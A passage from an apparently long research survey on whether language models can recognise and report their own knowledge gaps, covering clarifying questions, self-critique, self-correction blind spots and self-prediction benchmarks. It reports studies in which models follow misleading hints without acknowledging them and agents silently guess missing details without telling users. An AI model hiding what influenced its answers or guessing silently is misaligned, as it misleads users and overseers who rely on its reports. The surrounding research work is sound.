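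To decide which questions are worth asking, one needs to know how much each missing item matters, even when items help only in combination. The Shapley value can measure this because it averages over the orders in which one could supply the items. In the invented tax case that lacks both the donation rule and the bank interest, the model was right in 3% of runs with neither item, 4% with the rule alone, 3% with the interest alone and 85% with both. If *v* is the accuracy with the items in brackets supplied, then

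value of the rule = ½[*v*(rule) − *v*(neither)] + ½[*v*(both) − *v*(interest)]
= ½(4 − 3) + ½(85 − 3) = 41.5 points.

The same calculation for the interest gives ½(3 − 3) + ½(85 − 4) = 40.5 points. The two values add up to 82 points, the total gain from supplying both items.

The method also works when two items are interchangeable. Suppose accuracy is 20% with neither the text of the rule nor a worksheet that applies it, and 85% with either or both. Each item adds 65 points if given first and nothing if given second, so each has a value of 32.5 points.

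Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used Shapley values to study software tasks in which an agent must fix a problem described in a written report. They sorted the information missing from 112 badly underspecified reports into six categories, such as error messages, expected behaviour and software versions. They then had GPT-5 rewrite other reports to leave out one to three categories. The coding agent's success rate was 23.7% on 700 of these rewritten reports and 43.8% on the complete versions.

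Six categories give 64 combinations, too many to test on every report, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted success from the categories present and calculated Shapley values for its predictions. Error information had the largest average value, at 0.183, followed by details of how to implement the fix, at 0.098. A description of the expected behaviour had a value of 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain. The values also describe what tends to matter across many reports, which may differ from what caused a particular failure.

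How often a detail was missing was a poor guide to how much it mattered. Software version and environment details were missing from only 3% of the 112 reports, but they had a comparatively high value. A model that lists only the most common omissions could leave out a rarer one that matters more.

### Training a model to ask

A question about something important doesn't help if the user can't answer it. In an example from Vijayvargiya and colleagues, a person reporting a bug may be able to copy an error message but probably can't describe the internal state of a cache manager. They counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't.

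They then used reinforcement learning to train CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters, to ask questions before a coding agent starts work. The training rewarded questions that users could answer and questions about the kinds of information with high Shapley values. It also rewarded varied questions that didn't repeat each other. With answers to CLARITI's questions, the agent fixed 36.8% of the problems, about as many as with answers to GPT-5's. CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per problem, while GPT-5 asked 5.1.

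Part of this advantage may be specific to the test. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the complete report, which the researchers also used to decide whether a question was answerable. Real users may have forgotten some of what they wrote, or know things they left out.

CLARITI is also separate from the coding agent and can't observe its internal state. Its good questions must therefore come from having learned what such tasks usually require, much as a help-desk worker learns to ask for the error message. This makes little difference to a user, but because a model can ask for the right information without any introspection, good clarifying questions are weak evidence that it knows anything about its own gaps.

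### Sensible guess or unnoticed gap?

A model may have noticed a gap and reasonably decided not to ask about it. Questions take up the user's time, and many guesses are good. Suppose that a wrong guess costs the user *L* minutes, a question costs *c* minutes, and the guess is right with probability *p*. Asking is then worthwhile if

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

If it takes ten minutes to correct a restaurant booking and one minute to answer a question, the agent should ask only when it is less than 90% sure of the number of guests. An agent that follows this rule will have recall below 100% even if it notices every gap.

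Some of the evidence supports this objection. Pu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same incomplete tasks with different notes about the user. The agent asked 266 questions when the note said that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, but 124 when the note described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Since the missing information was the same, at least some of the difference must come from the agent's willingness to ask. In AM-BENCH, the same five models asked questions in 26.6% of incomplete runs with one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7% with the other three.

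But the agent with the busy executive also did worse. Access to the user raised its average score for partial progress by 16.7 points, compared with 25.6 points when the user was waiting to help. The agent evidently didn't ask some questions that were worth asking, at least if we ignore the executive's time.

Before testing the agent's questions, LHAW runs it several times on each incomplete task to find out whether a guess would have been good enough. If the agent never succeeds, and doesn't complete a different valid task instead, the missing information is critical. If it always succeeds, the gap is harmless and there was no need to ask. For other gaps, the outcome varies from run to run. Of 233 incomplete office tasks, 146 had critical gaps, 54 had gaps with varying outcomes and only 15 had harmless ones; the other 18 had become different tasks. The researchers had chosen to remove details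 that looked important and hard to guess, so harmless gaps are probably much more common in ordinary requests.

These trials don't show whether the agent knew it was guessing. To find out, Ning and colleagues read the written reasoning in failed runs by two agents. They call it a silent guess when the agent recognises that a detail is open and fills it in without asking, and a silent default when it never treats the detail as open. Accepting the pre-filled travel dates was a silent default. In another task, the user wanted a ride "with friends", and the agent made a silent guess that the group had at most four people and booked a car with one seat too few. Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning often mentioned the option of asking before it settled on a guess, so in those cases the model had noticed the gap but didn't tell the user.

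Both kinds occurred, so neither explanation accounts for all the questions the models failed to ask. Guessing also looks worse in iPrefBench than it would in everyday use, because the hidden details were meant to differ from the app's defaults. Assuming two guests could be sensible for most bookings and still be wrong in the test.

QuestBench largely avoids the problem because its questions don't burden the user. A model may be able to choose "No questions needed", but if it asks for the wrong value instead, a wish to spare the user can't explain the mistake. The extra step in iPrefBench does nearly the same for agents by telling them to look for open details. Claude Sonnet 5's recall of 85.0% with that step suggests that it could have asked most of the questions it left out in ordinary runs. But it may have noticed those gaps only because it was told to look for them.

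## When a model criticises its own answer, does it name the real flaw?

In a self-critique, a model states the flaws in an answer it has already given. The critique can cover any cause of error, including reasoning slips and false beliefs, whereas a model can use a clarifying question only to ask for a missing fact. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model that can tell an answer is poor can also point out the flaw to a person.

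### Why a model might find a flaw it has just made

In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) give a simple argument that self-critique shouldn't work, which is that a model aware of a flaw would logically not have produced it. Their tests fitted this argument, since even the best models of the time were poor at judging their own answers.

Saunders and colleagues argue that recognising an error can be easier than avoiding it. One of their tasks gives a model a logical formula and asks it to assign true or false to nine variables so that every clause holds. There are 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and finding one that works may take many attempts. To find a flaw in a proposed combination, the model only has to check the clauses until one fails.

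A model also has more text to work with when it reviews an answer than when it writes one. It writes the first step before the later steps exist, but during review it can compare that step with any later line that contradicts it.

These advantages don't help with every error. To find the mistake in the woman's tax return, a model needs to know the 2026 donation rule, and if it had recalled that rule, it would probably have applied it. Rereading the return wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a return that uses last year's rule is still internally consistent. Self-critique should therefore work better for slips that are visible in the text than for false beliefs.

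### Generating, judging and criticising

Saunders and colleagues trained each of their models to write answers (generating), judge whether an answer contained any flaw (discriminating) and describe a flaw in words (critiquing). The main task was to summarise what a passage says about a given topic. Because each model learned all three jobs, the researchers expected that knowledge of a mistake available to it in one job would also be available in the others.

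To put the three abilities on one scale, they measured how much each one helps in choosing between answers. *G* is the average quality of a single answer. For *D*, the model writes two answers to the same question, and the experimenter keeps the one that the model judges less likely to be flawed. For *C*, the model criticises both answers, a person decides whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is, and the experimenter keeps the answer with the less serious flaw. The gaps are then

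GD gap = *D* − *G*, GC gap = *C* − *G*, CD gap = *D* − *C*.

Suppose a model gets 60% of addition problems right. If it tries each problem twice, both answers are right 36% of the time, both are wrong 16% of the time, and one of the two is right 48% of the time. Choosing between the answers only matters in that 48%. If choosing by the model's judgement gives the right answer in three-quarters of these cases, *D* is 36 + 36 = 72%. If choosing by its critiques gives the right answer in two-thirds of them, *C* is 36 + 32 = 68%. The GD gap is then 12 points, the GC gap 8 and the CD gap 4. A positive CD gap suggests that the model can detect bad answers whose flaws it can't describe.

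The GD and GC gaps were positive wherever the models could do the task at all. The CD gap was positive for summaries and logical formulas, but negative for addition and for a reading-comprehension test. For summaries, this gap stayed about the same size in larger models. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in critiques.

The gap also reflects things other than unspoken knowledge. A model might recognise the style of a careless writer and mark the summary down without having found a flaw, which would raise *D*. Because a person checks each critique, a model can also guess at flaws and leave that person to discard the bad guesses, which raises *C*.

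These results come from older models, of the GPT-3 generation, which learned only by imitating human examples, without reinforcement learning. We can infer little from the size and direction of their gaps about models that reason at length before answering, although the same measurement would work on them.

### Bugs that a critic found and a classifier missed

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to record what each bug was. They then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-4-class models, called critics, to comment on the code. They also trained discriminators, which only had to predict whether someone had tampered with the code.

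The discriminators' scores did not predict well how the critics would do. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. If a discriminator's score reflected what a model knew, and a critique expressed some of that knowledge, the critics should have failed in those cases too. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator isn't enough to extract what a model knows, and they left the CD gap to future work.

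What a model appears to know depends on the method used to draw out its knowledge, which makes it hard to think of the model as having one store of knowledge that a critique partly reveals. A critic may work out a problem while writing about the code, whereas a discriminator has to give its score at once. A critic also makes several comments, so it has several chances to find the bug. The two kinds of model were also trained differently, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. But it does suggest that asking what is wrong with an answer may be worthwhile even when the model gives it high confidence.

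Longer critiques caught more bugs but also included more trivial complaints and reported more bugs that didn't exist. Adding items to a gap list involves the same trade-off between recall and precision.

### The same error under another name

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model treats an error differently when it appears to be the model's own. In one version of the test, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" as the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The blind spot is

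1 − P(correct | error in the model's reply) / P(correct | error in the user's message).

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80 = 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't use long reasoning. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. "Wait" contains no information about where the error is or what the right answer is, so the models must already have been able to correct the error in most of these cases.

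This doesn't yet test self-critique, because nobody asks the model to check its answer and it may stop after "The answer is 3". The score also counts correct final answers whether or not the output states what was wrong.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning, then asked it to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result. They counted a success only if the model explicitly rejected the claim. In other runs, they also repeated the claim word for word in a message from the user or in a block of stored memory. The table shows the success rates on maths problems.

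| Model | Claim only in its own reasoning | Repeated by the user | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 16.7% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Each figure comes from at most 30 problems, so differences of about ten points mean little. The researchers also used only problems where the model had not challenged the claim before being asked for an audit, which makes the first column lower than it would be for ordinary errors.

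The attention drawn by repeating a claim can't be the whole explanation, because the success rate rose by only 6.7 points when Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning. Warnings didn't help much either. When told that its previous thoughts might contain errors, Qwen2.5 72B named the wrong claim in 3.3% of cases. After such warnings, it usually recalculated the answer correctly without mentioning the claim. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes an internal error signal that a model can have without putting it into words. Amplifying that signal helped the model recognise errors and improved its final answers.

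A self-critique can therefore leave out an error that the model has already worked around. If the final answer is right, the omission does little harm, though it could still mislead someone who reuses the wrong intermediate figure.

### Explanations for the blind spot

Tsui traces the blind spot mainly to training data. In ordinary datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on just 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, even on maths problems, although over 98% of the examples weren't about maths.

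The second part of the explanation concerns who appears to be speaking. Tsui measured the average difference in two small models' activations between when an error was in the user's message and when it was in their own reply. Shifting the activations towards the user-message state made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. But "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical theory, but wherever the theory predicts a blind spot, it also implies that practically any added word would remove it. Tsui found that "But" and "However" worked less well than "Wait".

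If training on corrections fixes the blind spot, reasoning models should have little or none of it, which is what Tsui found. When its own reply contained an error, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without thinking, 79.3% with "Wait" added and 89.4% with thinking. In a small check by Chen and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 identified the incorrect claim every time, wherever it appeared. This kind of blind spot is probably a minor reason for poor self-critiques in current models that think before answering.

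### Planted errors and a model's own

A model that can add 1 and 1 correctly would hardly ever write 3 by itself. If someone plants that error in its answer, the model can easily recognise it on review. Its own errors are harder to recognise because it already failed to detect them while writing.

To test natural errors, Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, which means they could have recognised these errors in their own answers but didn't. They may be unable to recognise the rest, whoever makes them. This range isn't directly comparable with the 64.5%, which is a share of the errors a model can correct when they come from the user. But it suggests that models would miss most of their natural errors even if the user had made them. If the woman herself had claimed that she couldn't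 deduct her donation, a model working from last year's rule would have agreed with her.

The bugs that programmers inserted were also more serious, and harder for people to find, than the bugs annotators had already caught in ChatGPT's code. The critic was trained mostly on inserted bugs, and it learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them. So a critic can look better when tested on planted flaws than it would on errors that arise in use.

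The critic also found some naturally occurring flaws. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that an annotator had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique confirmed a substantial one in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The critic therefore helped people find real errors, although most of its reports didn't lead to a much lower rating.

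### Locating the first wrong step

Very few studies take an error that a model made naturally and compare the model's own criticism with the error someone else found. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Eight open models answered questions in maths, science and common sense. The researchers then asked each model to find the first error in the reasoning behind its wrong answers. Three stronger models, including GPT-5 mini, independently looked for the same error. When the three disagreed, the researchers used the earliest error any of them had identified as the reference.

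When the models had reasoned in continuous text, they pointed to the reference error or an earlier passage in only 30 to 45% of cases. In the other cases, they pointed to a later passage, often a consequence of the original mistake. When they had reasoned in numbered steps, the share that pointed to the reference error or earlier was 60 to 80%.

Counting earlier passages as correct is lenient, because a model that always named its first sentence as the flaw would score 100%. The larger models' choices instead clustered around the reference step. The reference is itself uncertain, because the three stronger models all chose the same step in only 51% of the numbered answers, although they were within one step of each other in 74%.

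Samanta and colleagues also ran something close to an intervention test. They deleted the reasoning from the criticised step onwards and let the model try again. The new attempt succeeded two to four times as often when the criticised step was at or before the reference error as when it came later. This supports the idea that the model had identified something that mattered, though restarting earlier also lets the model redo more of the problem.

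In the tests so far, the answers were already known to be wrong. When the models had to judge this themselves, they flagged 68.3% of wrong answers but also 33.1% of right ones. If 60% of a model's answers are right, about 42% of its flags would then be false alarms. Repeated rounds of checking and correcting made 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong and fixed only 6.2% of the initially wrong ones.

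Asking a model for flaws can itself create false alarms, because a model asked for three flaws is likely to supply three, however many there are. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) describes a method in which a model names three specific flaws in its answer. The paper acknowledges that all three may be matters of style, and that its results can't show whether the model found real problems.

A model may also be worse at reviewing its own work than another model's. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in reasoning about sound recordings. Only two of the models tested were better at judging their own reasoning than other models' reasoning. Some of the models that were best at finding errors did much worse on their own reasoning. One likely reason is that a model that misheard a recording will mishear it again when it checks.

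### Explaining an error after seeing the answer

A model should find it easier to criticise its answer once it knows the answer was wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each one to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and the 45-year-old's was mostly about hockey tickets. Guessing would get a third of the matches right. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right, while DeepSeek V4 got only 23% right, with an average confidence of 88%.

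Lee then revealed the ages and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4, the least accurate and most confident model, was also the most self-critical, using a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" in 68 of its 114 explanations. It had more errors to explain than most of the others, but that can't account for the difference, because GPT-4o did almost as badly and used such words in only 2 of 114 explanations.

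Lee calls this finding "confession without correction", but the study didn't test whether explaining an error corrects it. Each trial was a separate session, so nothing a model wrote in one could affect its answers in another. Testing correction would require giving the model a new matching task in the same session, after its explanation. Even a correct explanation might change nothing, since research agents sometimes find a flaw in their work and still keep the conclusion.

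Another part of the study comes closer to testing whether the explanations were faithful. In some sessions, Lee first told the models that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does for a teacher. If DeepSeek V4 erred because it treated formal writing as a sign of age, this hint should have helped. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84% with the hint, but DeepSeek V4's fell from 23% to 18%, a drop that could be due to chance. Either the stereotype wasn't the main cause of DeepSeek V4's errors, or a one-sentence hint was too weak to overcome it. The study used only three texts, which is too few to determine which explanation is right.

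## Can a model say what would change its answer?

When a model writes "I don't know your age" under a tax return, it implies that the woman's age could change the figure. Each item on a gap list is therefore a prediction about the model's own behaviour. Omissions are predictions too, so leaving out the donation rule implies that the model would give the same figure if it had the rule. An experimenter can check these predictions with the intervention test.

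The item about her age is correct if it means only that some ages would change the figure. But her age is a cause of the error only if her actual age would change the figure, and a model that doesn't know her age has to guess whether it would. Most taxpayers are under 65 and get no extra deduction for age, so her age was a poor guess at the cause.

Most research on this kind of prediction tests whether a model can predict when an edit to a prompt would change its answer, regardless of whether the new answer is better.

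### Influences that explanations leave out

Earlier work found that models often fail to mention things that changed their answers. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the first option was always correct. The models then tended to choose the first option but gave other reasons for their choice, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026).

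Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models, which acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers. Three ways of classifying the same replies gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A gap list is usually part of the final answer, so it may omit an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) counted 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint, and in 11.8% of them the model acknowledged the hint in neither its reasoning nor its final answer.

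Newer models fall for such hints less often, which leaves these tests with less to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its behaviour. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of cases such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a judgement and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the judgement on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score is

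(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is 10/30, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they decide. But much of that information wasn't specific to the model. For the top models in five families, average scores were 30 to 36% with their own explanations and 28 to 33% with explanations by outside models that had given the same answer.

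Explanations could also mislead. In 5 to 15% of cases, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the model's explanation. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it swerved.

### Nine questions about a model's own behaviour

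In these tests, the model explained itself in its own words, and researchers did not ask it whether a particular change would affect its answer. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) ask models such questions directly in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They study self-modelling, a model's ability to answer questions about its own behaviour correctly, however it arrives at the answers. Their benchmark has nine tasks, built on existing questions about maths, coding, safety and social bias.

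| Task | What the model must say | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flip decision | Whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer | Yes or no |
| Flip rate | How likely the edit is to change its answer | Probability |
| Perturbation choice | Which of three edits is most likely to change its answer | One of three |
| Component attribution | Which part of the prompt would change its answer most if removed | One of three |
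| Edit proposal | An edit that would change its answer | Text |
| Output prediction | What it would write in reply to a prompt | Text |
| Self-accuracy | How likely it is to answer a question correctly | Probability |
| Confidence recall | What confidence it stated when it answered earlier | Probability |
| Feature rate | How often its output would have some feature, such as a loop in its code | Probability |

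The first five tasks are the closest to a gap list, because they concern what would change the answer.

To measure how an edit actually changes a model's answers, Zeng and colleagues run the model repeatedly on the original prompt and on the edited one. For the flip decision, they compare the most common answer in each set of runs. For the flip rate, they pair every answer to the original with every answer to the edited prompt and take the share of pairs that differ. Suppose five runs on the original give A, A, A, A, B and five on the edited prompt give A, A, B, B, B. The most common answer has changed from A to B, and 14 of the 25 pairs differ, so the flip rate is 56%. The model makes its prediction in a separate session, where it can't see these answers.

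Raw scores on such tasks can be misleading. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can score 0.95 by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which makes the same guess every time:

skill = raw score − dummy predictor's score.

The model that always predicts no change has a skill of 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. If edits changed its answers half the time, the dummy baseline would score 0.50, and a model could get a higher skill score.

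Predictions with a negative skill score can still be useful. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 edits change the answer, and that a model flags 25 of these along with 95 that don't. It is right 880 times, so its raw score is 0.88 and its skill is −0.07. But someone who used the 120 flagged edits as a gap list would find half of the edits that change the answer (50% recall). The list's precision would be 21%, about four times that of random flags.

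### An edit that changes 623 to 622

One of the benchmark's examples is a school arithmetic problem. Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and the model must give their combined weight. Alex weighs 498 pounds, so the answer is 623. The edit adds a note that Alex's recorded weight in the dataset is 497 pounds.

Zeng and colleagues ran three leading models ten times each on the edited problem. GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. In separate sessions, all three predicted that the note would not change their answer. Judged by each model's most common answer, only Claude's prediction was correct.

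GPT-5.5 and Gemini detected the conflict between 497 and 498 both when making the prediction and when solving the problem. They predicted that they would rely on the relationship between the two weights, but when solving the problem they usually treated the note as an instruction to use the recorded weight. They may have predicted what a careful solver ought to do instead of what they would do.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake on a problem about how many hours two people would need to finish a jigsaw puzzle. The prompt also included an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Claude ignored that instruction in all five runs and correctly answered 1. But when asked which part of the prompt would change its answer most if removed, it chose the instruction. Removing the request for an answer in hours changed all five answers, four of them to 60, the number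 of minutes. To be faithful, a gap list would have to name the unit, even though the odd instruction would be a plausible item.

Zeng and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how common such failures are. Of the 18 models compared, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, at 0.147, where 1 would be perfect. The comparison used one run per prompt to limit costs, so some apparent changes could be due to chance.

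### What training improved

The researchers then trained three small open models with reinforcement learning. A helper model proposed edits to questions from about 100 datasets, with some edits meant to change the answer and others meant to preserve it. The model being trained answered the original and edited questions, and these answers determined which prediction was correct. It then received a reward for predicting its own behaviour correctly, plus a smaller one for using the required format.

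The table shows skill before and after training on a mixture of tasks. The dummy predictor scores zero on edit proposal and output prediction, so any success on those two tasks counts as skill. The third column averages the other seven.

| Model | All nine tasks | Seven tasks | Flip decision alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007 → 0.092 | −0.104 → 0.000 | −0.107 → −0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 → 0.120 | −0.013 → −0.002 | −0.068 → −0.089 |
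| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 → 0.127 | −0.027 → −0.001 | 0.082 → −0.027 |

Training raised the overall average for all three models, but on the seven tasks where a constant guess is a meaningful baseline, it only brought them up to about that baseline. On the flip decision, the yes-or-no question most like checking an item on a gap list, none of them beat a constant guess after training. Training on flip decisions alone didn't help much either, with final scores of −0.021, −0.087 and 0.013.

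Part of the gain came from training the models into giving more replies that a program can read, since unreadable replies count as wrong. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better predictions account for 88% of the improvement in Qwen's raw score, but only 45% for Llama and 38% for GPT-OSS.

The results were better when the models had to choose which of three edits was most likely to change their answer. Skill on this task rose from −0.058 to 0.112 for Llama, from 0.073 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.055 to 0.074 for GPT-OSS. A model may be able to rank candidate gaps even if it can't predict whether any one of them matters.

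Zeng and colleagues also tested something close to a gap list. Before an automated audit for unsafe behaviour, models described what they were uncertain about in a given scenario, what they might miss and what could push them past their limits. The auditing model read these statements before planning its attacks. This seemed to help it draw unsafe behaviour out of Llama and Qwen, but the effects were small and mostly within the margin of error. After self-modelling training, the statements from Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS all became more specific. But the auditor came to rely more on those from Llama and GPT-OSS even when a judge model rated them less accurate.

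### When another model predicts better

A model with special knowledge of its own decisions should predict them better than another model can. Zeng and colleagues tested this with models they had trained on the flip-rate task. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, perhaps because Qwen was the more capable model to begin with.

Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, each predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Qwen's skill score was 0.129 when predicting itself, compared with 0.067 for GPT-OSS predicting Qwen. GPT-OSS scored 0.125 when predicting itself, compared with 0.085 for Qwen predicting GPT-OSS. The own-model advantage was therefore inconsistent across the pairs tested, and general ability seems to matter at least as much.

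Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found stronger evidence that a model can learn to describe its own behaviour specifically. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were absent. The training examples described the model's behaviour before training. A second part of the training kept its answers close to the original ones, but its behaviour still shifted somewhat. Where the correct descriptions of the old and new behaviour differed, the model correctly described its new behaviour 79% of the time, even though every training example had described the old behaviour. On two other tasks, about moral judgements and refusals, the figures were 82% and 63%. The effect disappeared without the second part of the training.

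The researchers then copied activations from one prompt into another. When this shifted the model's answer, its description tended to shift in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that the model partly works out its answer in order to describe it. Singh and colleagues accept that such self-simulation gives a model information that an observer couldn't get from the prompt alone.

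Self-simulation is of limited use for listing knowledge gaps, though. Guo and colleagues' question included the whole original prompt, so the model could try the problem with and without the hint. But a model that doesn't recall the 2026 donation rule can't work out what it would answer if it had the rule.

### Proposing the change

To list its gaps, a model has to think of what would change its answer, but in most of the tests above, researchers supplied the change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to judge, for example, whether someone of a given age and education earned more than $50,000, and then to edit the description so that they would judge the opposite. There were only 1,920 combinations of age and education, so the researchers could run each model on all of them and find the smallest edit that would reverse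 its answer.

When the models could make any edit, 97% of their edits on the income data changed their judgement. But the edits were often much larger than necessary. On a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 had to turn a house it judged to be worth less than $1.5 million into one worth more. In 46% of cases it proposed the largest house allowed, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Similarly, if a model listed every piece of information it might be missing, supplying it all would probably change the answer, but the list wouldn't show which item mattered.

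When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would change a model's answer, the share of edits that did so on the income data fell to 36%, because most were now too small. Across all the datasets, the models found the smallest edit that would change their answer only 15% of the time.

Difficulty with the arithmetic of comparing edits can't explain these failures, since o3 always picked the nearest of four options in a separate test. Random variation in the judgements can't explain them either. When the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. A more likely reason is that the models weren't trying to predict their own judgements. None of 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning considered what the model would judge after an edit, and they often referred to the boundary of some external model. Instructing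 models to predict their own judgements barely helped, raising the share of successful edits on the house-price data from 21% to 23%.

These models are now more than a year old. The 2026 benchmark includes a similar task, edit proposal, in which the three small models succeeded in about half to two-thirds of cases. However, both crude and precise edits receive credit.

### The reason given and the reason inferred

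In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared the reasons models gave for their choices with reasons inferred from their past choices. Four small models, each tested with and without extended reasoning, chose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. After each choice, the model said which attribute had mattered most.

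For each model and setting, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 4,800 choices on each topic:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + Σ *b*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where *p* is the probability of choosing option A, *d*ᵢ is A's lead over B on attribute *i*, from −2 to 2 levels, and *b*ᵢ is the weight that the choices imply for that attribute. The inferred reason is the attribute whose product *b*ᵢ*d*ᵢ gives the most support to the predicted choice.

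Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 0.6 for safety. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety 1.2, so the inferred reason is efficacy. The model's stated reason might be safety, though, because the difference in levels is larger for safety.

The fitted models predicted 80.4% of new choices, so the choices were fairly systematic, but the language models named the inferred reason only 61.0% of the time. In many of the disagreements, the top two attributes were close. The stated and inferred reasons differed 42% of the time where the top two attributes were closest, but only 11% of the time in the quarter of cases where one attribute stood out most clearly. The language models also rarely cited an irrelevant attribute such as packaging symmetry.

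The inferred reason is an estimate from a simple formula fitted to past choices, so Freedman and Toni checked it by deleting one attribute at a time from the prompt. They did this in the 314 cases, across three settings, where the inferred and stated reasons differed. Deleting the inferred reason changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and deleting the stated reason changed it in 36.0%. In these cases, the formula was usually a better guide to what mattered than the model's statement.

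### When a correct prediction is enough

A model can predict its behaviour correctly without knowing what caused it. In one earlier study, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites a simpler explanation. Models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. Singh and colleagues suggest that training may also teach a model facts about its own preferences, which it later recalls without observing any decision.

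For this reason, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) calls for evidence about a model's internal processes as well as its behaviour. Zeng and colleagues likewise do not claim that their tests show why a model acts as it does.

A gap list doesn't have to meet that standard. If the woman's model had written "check this year's rule on donations", and checking the rule had corrected the figure, the item would have been faithful regardless of how the model came to write it.

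But to identify missing information, a model has to predict what would make its answer right, and most of these tests check only whether the answer changes. The note about Alex's weight changed the answer from 623, which was correct, to 622. A model that had predicted this change would have predicted its own behaviour accurately, but it wouldn't have identified missing information.

The internal cause of an error matters more to a developer who wants to prevent it from recurring. In the study of questions about two scientists, a model that listed the scientists' profiles as missing would have helped a user, because the user could paste them in. But a developer who took the missing profiles as the cause of the error might add more biographies to the training data, even though in many cases the model already had the facts.

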